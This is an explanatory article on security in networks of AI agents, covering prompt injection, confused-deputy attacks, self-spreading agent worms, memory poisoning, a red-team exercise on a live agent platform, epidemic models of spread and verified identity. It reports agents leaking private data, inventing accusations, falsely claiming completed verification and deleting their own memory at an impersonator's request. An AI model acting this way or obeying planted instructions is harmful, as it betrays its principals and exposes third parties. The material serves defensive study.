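# Identity, trust and context in networks of AI agents

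## Agents, principals and the boundaries between them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent built on the same model can search the web, run code, edit files or call a bank's payment service, then use the result to choose its next step. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it perceives its environment, keeps state from one turn to the next, makes and carries out plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

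Filtering the input and output is mostly enough for a model that takes one input and gives one output. Chu points out that this doesn't work for agents, because a combination of actions can be harmful even if the agent had permission to take each one. Agents in networks now also hand each other tasks, files and permissions, so an agent that is mistaken or compromised, meaning that an attacker steers its behaviour, can affect programs and people that it never had direct access to. Researchers disagree about which boundary to strengthen against this.

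### Why a model has no line between data and instructions

Before each step, the model reads its context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the principal's request, messages from other agents, retrieved documents, tool results, and notes it saved to memory earlier. Software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts what comes next. Developers mark the parts with role labels or delimiters, but most of these markers are also tokens in that sequence, and nothing forces the model to treat a passage labelled "document" differently from one labelled "instruction".

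Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter gives the model the hidden line along with the rest of the CV.

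Telephone networks once had this confusion too. Switches took their commands over the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control them, until a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) treats SQL injection (malicious database commands slipped in among ordinary entries) as the same kind of vulnerability. David C thinks the comparison with SQL is dangerous, because SQL injection has a proper fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer who uses parameterised queries can be sure that the engine never runs a value as a command. A language model makes no such distinction, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

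Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) turned this intuition into a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Their argument starts from the embedding, the step that converts each token into a list of numbers. The word "send" gets the same numbers whether it appears in the developer's instructions or on an attacker's web page. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible detector that uses only these numbers to tell them apart has an error rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of numbers) to 1 (the two distributions never overlap). At a TV of 0.9, the detector still mislabels one item in twenty, and its error rate is zero only when TV is exactly 1.

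The rest of the proof concerns how the model handles text it can't sort. A transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all the positions in its input, so untrusted text enters the same calculation that decides whether to call a tool or refuse a request. Training covers a finite number of examples, but an attacker can encode the same request in unlimited ways. So no mechanism inside the model can guarantee that those decisions depend only on the untrusted text's meaning, not its encoding. Even a model that met this standard could still follow a plainly worded injection every time.

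A weakness of the theorem is that Pant and colleagues assume, but don't derive, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the deeper layers, where the numbers already reflect the surrounding labels. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show how often attacks succeed. And the theorem doesn't apply to some designs that separate the two kinds of text by construction, for example by giving the model one encoder for instructions and another for documents, or by having an ordinary program outside the model decide which tool calls go through.

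Labels still help in practice. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats them as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. It also points out that people often want an agent to pick up new instructions as it works, for example from a tool's description or an add-on that teaches it a skill. Requiring agents to ignore every instruction they find would make them much less useful. An agent therefore needs some way to decide which instructions to accept, but it usually can't tell where an instruction came from.

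### Several agents at work

In the simplest arrangement of several agents, an orchestrator divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a version for programmers in which a lead agent assigns research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel. Those teammates also coordinate with each other, which makes them peers as well as subagents. Peers may exchange messages directly or communicate through shared state, meaning memory, files, databases or message boards that several agents read and write.

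Agents with different owners can also meet on a common platform. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a hypothetical restaurant whose manager agent urgently needs an ingredient. The agent asks several suppliers' agents for a price and a delivery time, chooses a supplier, and sends an order with proof that the restaurant authorised the purchase. The restaurant cannot choose what the supplier's agent reads or which model it runs on.

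All of these arrangements involve delegation, in which one party gives another the right to act for it, usually within limits. Delegation makes it harder to keep track of who the principal is. A subagent takes orders directly from the orchestrator but acts for a person several steps away, who may not know the subagent exists.

Suppose a company's finance office runs four agents. A supervisor receives requests from staff and divides up the work, a researcher reads the web, a validator checks what the researcher reports, and an executor holds the credential for the company's bank account and can send payments. The finance manager asks the supervisor to pay a software supplier's annual fee. The supervisor has the researcher look up the current price and the supplier's bank details, the validator compares the findings with the request, and the executor pays. The account number on the payment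 came from a web page, by way of two other agents. This happened despite a seemingly sensible division of labour, in which the researcher reads strangers' web pages but can't send payments, and the executor doesn't read web pages.

### What the two protocols carry

Two open standards carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects an agent to its tools. The application that runs the model connects to servers, which can offer tools (functions for the model to call), resources (data for it to read) and prompts (templates for messages). MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits when they released the current version, dated 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request in this version stands alone, carrying the protocol version, the client's name and capabilities, the name of the tool and the arguments for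 it. The server returns either a result or a request for something it still needs, such as the user's confirmation. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the specification, the maintainers tell developers to treat a tool's description of itself as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and to obtain the user's consent before the model calls any tool. They acknowledge that the protocol can't enforce either rule.

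Agents use the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, to pass work to one another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the protocol moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed version 1.0 as the supported version in November. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarizes the standard as four objects. An agent card is a public file that lists an agent's skills, its address and how to authenticate to it, and the owner can sign it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed, or waiting for authorization. Agents exchange messages, and an artifact is whatever the task produced.

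A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client sees the agent's card, the task's progress and the result, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This suits companies that want to do business without exposing their systems to each other. It also means that a client can receive an answer without seeing the documents that shaped it.

### Four questions about one message

In the finance office example, the validator receives a message from the researcher giving the supplier's fee as €4,000 and the account number. Deciding whether the validator should trust this message means answering four separate questions.

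Authentication establishes who sent the message, usually through a credential, which is a key, certificate or token that proves an identity or grants a permission. In this case the researcher really did send it. Authorization determines whether the sender may ask for what the message requests. The researcher may report what it found but has no right to order a payment, so much depends on whether the agents further along treat the message as a finding or as an order. A credential can't show whether the message is true. The page may have been out of date, the model may have misread it, or a fraudster may have written it. Finding out what else has influenced the message requires provenance, a record of where a piece of information came from and what has changed it since. A useful record would go back beyond the researcher to the pages it read and any old notes in its memory.

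The protocols help mostly with authentication and authorization, and even there the labels need careful reading. The client fills in its own name in an MCP request, and the protocol leaves granting access to a separate exchange with an authorization server.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac that shows how earlier content can influence an agent's response to a later message. The app had a memory feature that stored facts about the user between conversations. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in that memory that made the app send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. Checking the sender during those conversations would not have revealed the attack, because the user and the app were both genuine and the requests were ordinary. The malicious instructions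 had entered earlier, through a document that the user might have forgotten.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates an authorization problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive some debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory called SYSX, so Hardy and colleagues gave it permission to write to files in that directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records.

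A user once named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write a user's output anywhere in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and no way to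 specify which to use for a particular file. A program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it has been called a confused deputy ever since.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler uses its own capability to write to the statistics file and one supplied by the user to write the debugging output. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

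An agent can be misused in the same way as Hardy's compiler. The tools and credentials its principal gave it correspond to the compiler's licence, and any text it reads corresponds to the file name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which someone hid instructions in a code file and Claude Code, a programming agent, followed them. The attacker had no access to the developer's machine, so the instructions made the agent use its own access to read secret keys there and send them out inside a network lookup. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its makers had mistakenly exempted the one that triggered this lookup. Chu reviewed 116 papers and traces every attack on agents' tools in that collection to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", in which outside text gains the authority that belongs to the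 principal. This matches Hardy's pattern, although the claim that it covers every attack calls for some caution because one person sorted the papers and no second reader checked the sorting.

The problem is harder to fix in an agent than it was in the compiler. The compiler received the user's file name in a fixed slot, so Hardy could fix the problem by changing what went into that slot. An agent has no such slot because it works out its next action from its whole context at once. This is roughly why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage rather than waiting for a cure. Capabilities would still restrict what an agent can reach, but if the executor held capabilities for two bank accounts, a sentence on a web page could determine which one it used.

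### Where to put the barrier

There are five positions on where to put the strongest barrier between that web page and the company's money. Supporters of verified identity would require every agent to prove who it is, and for whom it acts, before any other agent acts on its messages. Supporters of limited authority expect some agent to be fooled eventually, so they would allow the executor to pay only known suppliers, up to a small sum. Those who favour separating contexts would never let text from the open web reach an agent that can move money, except in some narrow form such as a bare number. Others would have one or more validators weigh each claim and the record of the agent that made it. The fifth group, which puts the least emphasis on how the agents reached their decision, would have a rule, a program or a person check the payment itself before it goes to the bank.

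## How a compromise spreads from one agent to others

In the finance office, a fraudster who writes a web page controls one input to one of the four agents. Supporters of all five positions accept that this can be enough for the fraudster to move the company's money, even if every agent does only what its principal allows.

A compromise spreads most simply through a page containing instructions to do something harmful and then send the same instructions to the next agent. Researchers call this a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. A conventional worm needs a software flaw in every machine it enters, but this kind needs only agents that can read and send messages.

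A false claim can spread even if it contains no instruction. Suppose the page contains the false claim that the supplier has changed banks. The researcher reports this, the validator finds a second site that copied the first, and the supervisor tells the executor that two agents have confirmed the new account. This is trust propagation. The executor relies on the supervisor because the supervisor relied on the validator, although none of them has added any evidence. An agent that merely misreads a page can start the same chain.

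Sometimes an agent in the middle rewords the request. For example, an outsider asks the researcher to find out which accounts the company pays from, and the researcher politely asks the executor in its own words. The executor sees a question from a colleague, with no sign that it came from an outsider.

Influence can also persist in memory, as the instructions planted in the ChatGPT app did. If the researcher saves a note with the supplier's "new" account number, it may use that number a year later, after the fraudster has taken the page down. Real attacks often combine these routes. Other routes include hijacking the software that assigns tasks and tampering with a library that many agents load.

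### The worms of 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built Morris II, a worm that targets email assistants and is named after the Morris worm of 1988. It exploits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for documents similar to the current request and adds them to the model's context. The assistant stores each incoming email in such a database, so when the user asks for a draft reply, the model also receives similar emails.

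Along with some ordinary text, the attacker's email contains a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to set aside its usual restraints. It also contains an instruction to copy the whole passage into whatever the model writes, and a harmful task, in this case to list private details from the user's other emails. If the software retrieves this email, the user's next message may go out with the private details and a fresh copy of the worm, which the recipient's assistant stores in turn. Nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the attack does depend on an application that stores, retrieves and processes strangers' emails automatically.

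Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose mail is a standard research dataset. They planted the worm in each employee's mailbox and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write new emails, expand drafts and answer messages, 1,000 times each. When the software supplied 20 stored emails as context, about one in five replies and expanded drafts contained both an exact copy of the worm and at least one leaked item. The worm spread less through new emails written from a subject line alone, because the software retrieved it less often.

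Retrieval was the main obstacle. A worm that began with Wikipedia's opening paragraph on Enron was retrieved 77.1% of the time when the software retrieved 70% of the mailbox, but one that began with generic greetings was retrieved only 19.5% of the time. When Cohen and colleagues passed the worm along chains of 20 employees, assuming successful retrieval at each step, it copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context. Results also varied by model. At the end of the chain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still passed the worm on nearly every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 64% of the time.

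The researchers tested the worm in a laboratory, on an assistant they had written themselves. The worm couldn't send the stolen details to the attacker, because the model doesn't choose who receives the emails it writes. The details went to the victims' own correspondents instead, which could embarrass the victims but would be of limited use to an attacker. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) later reproduced the attack on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024 that is newer than the models the attack was designed for.

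Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that compares what the model reads with what it writes and raises an alarm when the two overlap too much. It caught every worm in their test, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless emails. Such a filter would probably find much less overlap if an intermediary had reworded the request.

The second demonstration, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), used an image. It simulated agents that could see pictures and kept an album of recent ones. In each round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent picked a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the picture. The researchers made small changes to one picture so that an agent would pick it whatever the conversation was about, and would then produce a harmful sentence the researchers had chosen in advance.

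Nearly all agents had produced the sentence by the 24th round in a group of 256, and before the 32nd in a group of one million. The paper's title correctly attributes this to a single image, but the million-agent run started with that image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. By the paper's formula, starting from one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds even if every contact had passed the image on. The difference is small because the number of infected agents grows exponentially at first.

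It is harder to say what this means for agents with real work to do, because the simulated agents did little except chat, and Gu and colleagues had computed the image for the particular models the agents ran on. Ordinary written instructions, which they also tried, didn't infect a single agent. In one setting, shrinking the agents' memory from an album of ten pictures to two cut the share misbehaving in round 16 from 78% to 54%, because the bad picture dropped out sooner.

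*Prompt Infection* (2024) then showed that text can spread by itself among agents cooperating on a task, passing from one agent's output to the next one's input without a mailbox in between. Later researchers described other things that can spread. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes Flooding, in which false knowledge passes between agents and stays in their memories, and CORBA, in which agents stop working and cause others to stop too. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adds AgentHopper, which targets programming assistants and uses code repositories to survive and to reach new victims.

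### Worms that edit an agent's own instructions

Morris II does nothing until a search happens to retrieve it. A worm can avoid depending on a search by getting into a file that the agent reads regularly. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm of the same name that uses this approach against OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents run continuously, keep files on their owners' machines and take part in group chats on services such as Telegram and Discord. At the start of each session, an agent reads a file of standing instructions, one section of which ends with "Don't ask permission. Just do it." The agent can also edit that file.

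An infected agent sends a newcomer to the chat what looks like a routine configuration update. If the newcomer saves it, the attacker's text becomes part of its standing instructions. A second entry, in the instructions' section on group chats, tells the newcomer to send the same update to whoever joins next. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of delivering the update: a link to a web page, a recommended add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, and text pasted into the chat. They combined these with three harmful tasks, collecting information about the machine, wasting its resources, and fetching new instructions from the attacker's website.

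The worm was tested in 180 trials on unmodified OpenClaw software with one model, Minimax M2.5, and the attacking agent had up to three attempts per trial. In 85% of trials, the victim saved the text, carried out the harmful task after a restart and sent the worm onwards. The add-on worked in 95% of its trials, and the other two methods in 80% each. In a follow-up with 15 restarts, no agent removed the text from the file, and the agents carried out the task after 12 of the restarts.

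The paper also reports that every agent that saved the text went on to spread it (166 of 166). Here, spreading means only sending the text, because the researchers announced a new arrival and checked what the infected agent wrote. To test whether the next agent gives in, Zhang and colleagues ran five chains of up to five hops. The worm made 20 of 22 attempted hops. Three chains reached the fifth hop, and the other two broke at the third and fourth. Each agent in these chains had to write the message out again, and the wording weakened from a coordinator's directive to a suggestion from a peer. Web pages and add-ons don't weaken in this way, because each victim receives the same file.

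A revised version of the paper, which renames the worm AgentWorm, reports a lower overall success rate of 63% over 2,250 trials on five models. The attack also worked on Hermes, a framework from a different developer, after the researchers adapted it to get past a scanner that inspects new add-ons. It succeeded there in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw. The weakness therefore doesn't seem to be unique to OpenClaw.

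Zhang and colleagues then tested defences on four of the models, where the attack's starting rate was 65%. General advice in the agent's instructions to be careful lowered the rate to 55%, and an explicit ban on changing its own files at a stranger's request lowered it to 37%. The ban describes the attack almost exactly, but its effect was limited because the agent reads it in the same file as the worm and often follows whichever is more specific about what to do next.

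Restricting the commands that the agent could run stopped the harmful task every time, but the agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. An operator who watched only for damage would have missed the infection. The attack failed completely only when the researchers ran the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose changes disappear at the end of the session. The sandbox kept the worm from altering the file.

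Few operators seem to use that protection. Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configurations posted on GitHub. Of the 50 that came from active deployments or backups of real ones, none used a sandbox or restricted commands, although 31 required callers to authenticate. Authentication doesn't stop the worm, because it arrives in a session that has already passed that check. People who publish their configuration files may not be typical of OpenClaw's users. The test chats had no people or other traffic in them, so the researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly in real chats.

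Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, argue that a file becomes dangerous to agents when it is read, though people usually worry about who can write to it. An attacker's sentence on a disk is harmless until it enters the context of an agent that can do damage. In the pattern they describe, an agent writes tainted text to a file, some agent later reads the file into its context, and that agent then takes a risky action. Days may pass between the steps.

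To find files that could be used this way, Zha and Wang wrote a program that traces how text moves through a framework's code. It found 31 in three frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the maintainers work on fixes. A typical example is a task list that the agent checks on a timer, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to act. The contents of 26 files enter the context as though the user had just typed them, and the agents obeyed text in that position more often than text in their background settings. The paper describes these rates only as "high" and "lower".

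Their worm crossed three hops between different frameworks without being adapted to each one. They had also optimised its text to survive summarising and paraphrasing. Zhang and colleagues observed fading in a message that was not designed to withstand rewording, so a worm like this one may not fade in the same way.

An attacker doesn't always need a worm to get something into an agent's memory. Chu describes MINJA, an attack that plants records there using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. That rate covers only planting the record, and the harm would come in a later session.

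### An attack on a live platform

The worms above ran on purpose-built test systems. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had already been interacting for weeks. Each agent represented a person and ran on one of several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class models. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent private messages, scheduled meetings, and exchanged money and goods. They also voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. The platform limited tool use and made agents wait 30 minutes between posts.

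In their first attack, a relay, the researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a game, with instructions to look up its principal's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions to it. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then the attack had used over 100 model calls. The platform charged these to the victims' principals, which left less budget for the agents' real work.

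In the second attack, a smear, the attacker persuaded one agent to post a made-up warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and add invented support. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted the warning. Other agents added false details of their own, such as a claim that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, and the person whose agent started the thread had neither written nor approved the warning.

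It is hard to tell from these numbers how much of the pile-on was spontaneous, because Microsoft Research doesn't separate comments by agents it had nudged from comments by agents that joined in unprompted. If the attacker influenced 150 of the 299 comments, much less of the pile-on was spontaneous than if it influenced ten.

In the third attack, the researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each one contacted a victim about the same fictitious audit and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. A victim that asked them for confirmation got it from the same attacker. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as several independent parties.

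One victim received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds. It replied with a report that named five agents it had been messaging privately, summarised each conversation, and gave timestamps and message counts. Another worked through the auditors' checklist and disclosed its past dealings. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, where the false claim could keep influencing it. A fourth reported that it had completed the verification, although the system's logs contained no record of this. Some agents refused, and one wrote that several accounts saying the same thing did not amount to a credential.

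The fourth attack extracted private data through an intermediary. A principal had given an agent details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. Without contacting that agent, the attacker told a second one that it was the first agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about its setup and report back. The intermediary turned this terse instruction into a friendly introduction, explained that it wanted to be useful, and expanded the request into a questionnaire. Over five messages it collected all four details and passed them to the attacker.

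Here the intermediary improved the attack by supplying a plausible manner and a reason for asking, and its message contained no trace of the person behind it. Even if the target had authenticated the sender perfectly, it would have learned only that a real colleague was asking. Microsoft Research points out that someone tracing messages across the whole platform could see the pattern, but no single agent could. Agents also passed fabricated security alerts on to their human principals, so the attacker reached people it had never contacted.

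Resistance spread through the platform too. One agent, with only a general instruction to protect its principal's data, began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some had picked up the new norms before anyone attacked them. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group without the manifesto, so something else may have changed the agents' behaviour. The manifesto also spread much as the smear did, through a popular post whose phrases other agents repeated, so careless habits could presumably spread the same way.

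These case studies show that each attack can happen. Microsoft Research gives no success rates and doesn't report repeating any attack. It reports that "many" agents complied with the false auditors and "a subset" resisted, but doesn't say how many, or whether the newer models did better than GPT-4o. It also says that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of the attacks, though whether this makes the network the source of the danger is a separate dispute. Microsoft Research calls for controlled benchmarks and, for now, recommends limiting how far and how fast messages travel, quarantining suspected outbreaks, checking that apparently separate agents are independent, and recording each message's sender, recipient and content.

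### The arithmetic of spread

Whether a message dies out or spreads through a network depends largely on how many peers each affected agent contacts and how likely each peer is to comply. Multiplying these two numbers gives what epidemiologists call the reproduction number, R, which here is the average number of new agents each affected agent affects. If every agent contacts three peers and each peer complies half the time, R is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The first agent affects 1.5 others, those affect 2.25 more, and after five hops the total is 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.4 + 5.1 + 7.6, or about 21 agents.

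If a modest improvement in the agents' judgement lowers the chance of complying to 0.3, R falls to 0.9. Each hop then adds fewer agents on average than the one before, so the outbreak stops by itself instead of growing indefinitely. Even with no limit on the number of hops, the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 agents, including the first.

Expected number of affected agents, including the first:

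| Hops allowed | R = 1.5 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 171 | 6.9 |
| No limit | grows without end | 10 |

The table shows that a hop limit caps the damage even if the agents remain just as easy to fool, and that it helps most when R is above 1. But something has to count the hops, and simple software would probably have restarted the count at zero in the onboarding attack, because the intermediary wrote a new message of its own.

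These are averages, and individual outbreaks vary a lot. With three peers and a chance of 0.5, the first three peers all refuse one time in eight, and the outbreak eventually dies out about 24% of the time even though R is 1.5. These odds offer a defender little protection because an attacker can try again. A single test in which the attack dies out is also weak evidence that a network is safe.

The calculation also assumes that agents respond independently. Agents that run the same model under similar instructions may all comply with the same message or all reject it. In the extreme case, a single coin toss decides for everyone. Half the time nobody complies, and the rest of the time everybody does and five hops reach 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents. The average rises from 21 to about 180, although each agent is as likely to comply as before. The Morris II results suggest that models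 differ in how readily they pass a worm on, so a mixture of models might help. However, Gu and colleagues infected a population split evenly between two models by designing their image for both.

The other assumption is an endless supply of fresh peers, and whether it holds depends on the shape of the network. In a ring, each agent talks only to its two neighbours, one of which has already seen the message. That leaves at most one new contact per agent, so R can't exceed 1. Microsoft's relay had the same limit because the message told each agent to pick just one other. It reached six agents in a row but could not have grown exponentially. In a star, the spread depends on whether the orchestrator in the middle complies, since it talks to everyone. A group chat is worse still for the defender. If one message reaches 20 agents and only one in ten complies, R is 2.

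R also weights all agents equally. The finance office has only four agents, so an outbreak there can't be large, but the company still loses its money if the compromise reaches the executor.

R is hard to estimate in practice. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents and found that 31.2% succeeded, or 4.2% once the system had four defences. If those figures could be read as the chance that each peer complies, three peers would give an R of 0.94 without the defences and 0.13 with them. Zhang and colleagues estimate an R of 4.2 for their own worm, based on five peers and a 0.84 chance for each. The two studies' estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, and the attacks behind them are so different that neither estimate is much help in judging the other.

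Everything so far has left out recovery. Gu and colleagues include it in their model of paired chats. Let c be the share of agents that carry the bad image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The share then changes at the rate

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections. It includes the factor (1 − c) because a carrier can only infect an agent that isn't already a carrier, and the 2 because only half the agents ask questions in any round. The second term counts recoveries. If β is no greater than 2γ, the infection dies out, however many agents had it at the start. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 80% when β is 1 and γ is 0.1. A defender can therefore lower β by making agents harder to infect, or raise γ by cleaning them up faster.

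Zhang and colleagues ran a similar simulation of 40,000 OpenClaw agents with five contacts each. At a recovery rate of 5% per cycle, as infected agents were cleaned, 95% to 97% of the agents ended up infected, depending on the model they ran. Raising the rate to 50% reduced this to between 37% and 58%. At that rate, the worm died out if each agent had only one contact but survived if each had two. Nobody has measured how quickly real operators would find and clean infected agents. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers have studied recovery far less than spread, especially where traces of an attack remain in memories, files, permissions that an agent has already passed on, or new agents that an infected one has created.

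## The case for verified identity

An operator cleaning up an infected network has to know which agents to shut off, what access they hold and on whose behalf they were acting. Supporters of verified identity would settle this in advance by giving every agent its own name, a way to prove it, and a link to the person or organisation responsible for it. Standards bodies and the engineers who run companies' login systems mostly start with identity, as do researchers who want AI systems to carry IDs. One of those engineers, Pieter Kasselman, explained why at a June meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record his argument as "Before we can reason around authz, we need to solve identity", where "authz" is short for authorization.

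### One key for four agents

Suppose the finance office's four agents share one API key, a fixed secret string that gives access to a service. After a fraudulent payment, the bank's log shows that someone used the key, but not which agent used it. The company can cancel the key, but this stops all four agents and any other software that uses it.

Lending an agent a person's password is worse, because a payment the finance manager never saw is then logged under the manager's name. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern. It is a particular problem in finance and health care, where organisations need to prove afterwards who did what. According to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions argued to NIST that when an agent fails,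 a company must be able to reconstruct events and separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

Without verified identity it is also hard to tell one attacker from ten. Some systems let agents vote, and their designers claim the result is reliable as long as the share of malicious members stays below a certain limit. Yang and colleagues call such claims incomplete unless the system has rules for who counts as a member. If nine honest agents vote and an attacker can open ten accounts for free, the attacker wins ten to nine. If every account must trace back to a verified owner, and each owner gets one vote, the attacker loses nine to one. Tracing accounts to owners would also have shown that the three false auditors on Microsoft's platform belonged to one owner.

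### Impersonation in a live test

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. The agents talked to their owners and to other people on Discord. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven case studies from the test, and in several of them it mattered who was asking.

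In one case, an agent called Ash refused a researcher's requests on Discord. The researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had stayed the same, so it refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and handed over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but this works only on platforms that have such an ID.

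Even when nobody impersonated the owner, the agents carried out most tasks that strangers asked for, as long as the tasks didn't look harmful. One researcher complained to Ash about a lost email, said time was running out, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned 124 records of senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including that number and a bank account number.

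The impersonation case supports the argument for verified identity directly, because a check by ordinary software would have given the same answer in both channels. The other cases support it less well, because the agents didn't mistake the strangers for their owners and helped them anyway. A verified identity would have given a program something reliable to check, but somebody would still have had to write the rule that only the owner may read the owner's mail.

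Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and didn't measure how often they occur. They also gave the agents unusually free access to their machines and let untrusted people message them, against OpenClaw's security advice.

### From a key pair to a working credential

Proof of identity usually depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The executor keeps one key private and shares the other, the public key. It signs a message by running a calculation on the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the private key is practically impossible.

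A signature shows only that the signer holds a particular key, so the bank also needs to know whose key it is. An authority that the bank trusts checks the executor's claim to its name, then signs a certificate, which is a short file containing the name, the public key and an expiry date. When the executor connects, it sends the certificate and signs some data unique to that connection, so an eavesdropper can't reuse a recording of an earlier one. The bank does the same with its own certificate, and this two-way check is called mutual TLS.

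Anyone who has a copy of an API key can use it. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for this reason. The document, by engineers at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, treats an agent as a workload, the industry's word for a running piece of software. This lets companies use identity systems they already have.

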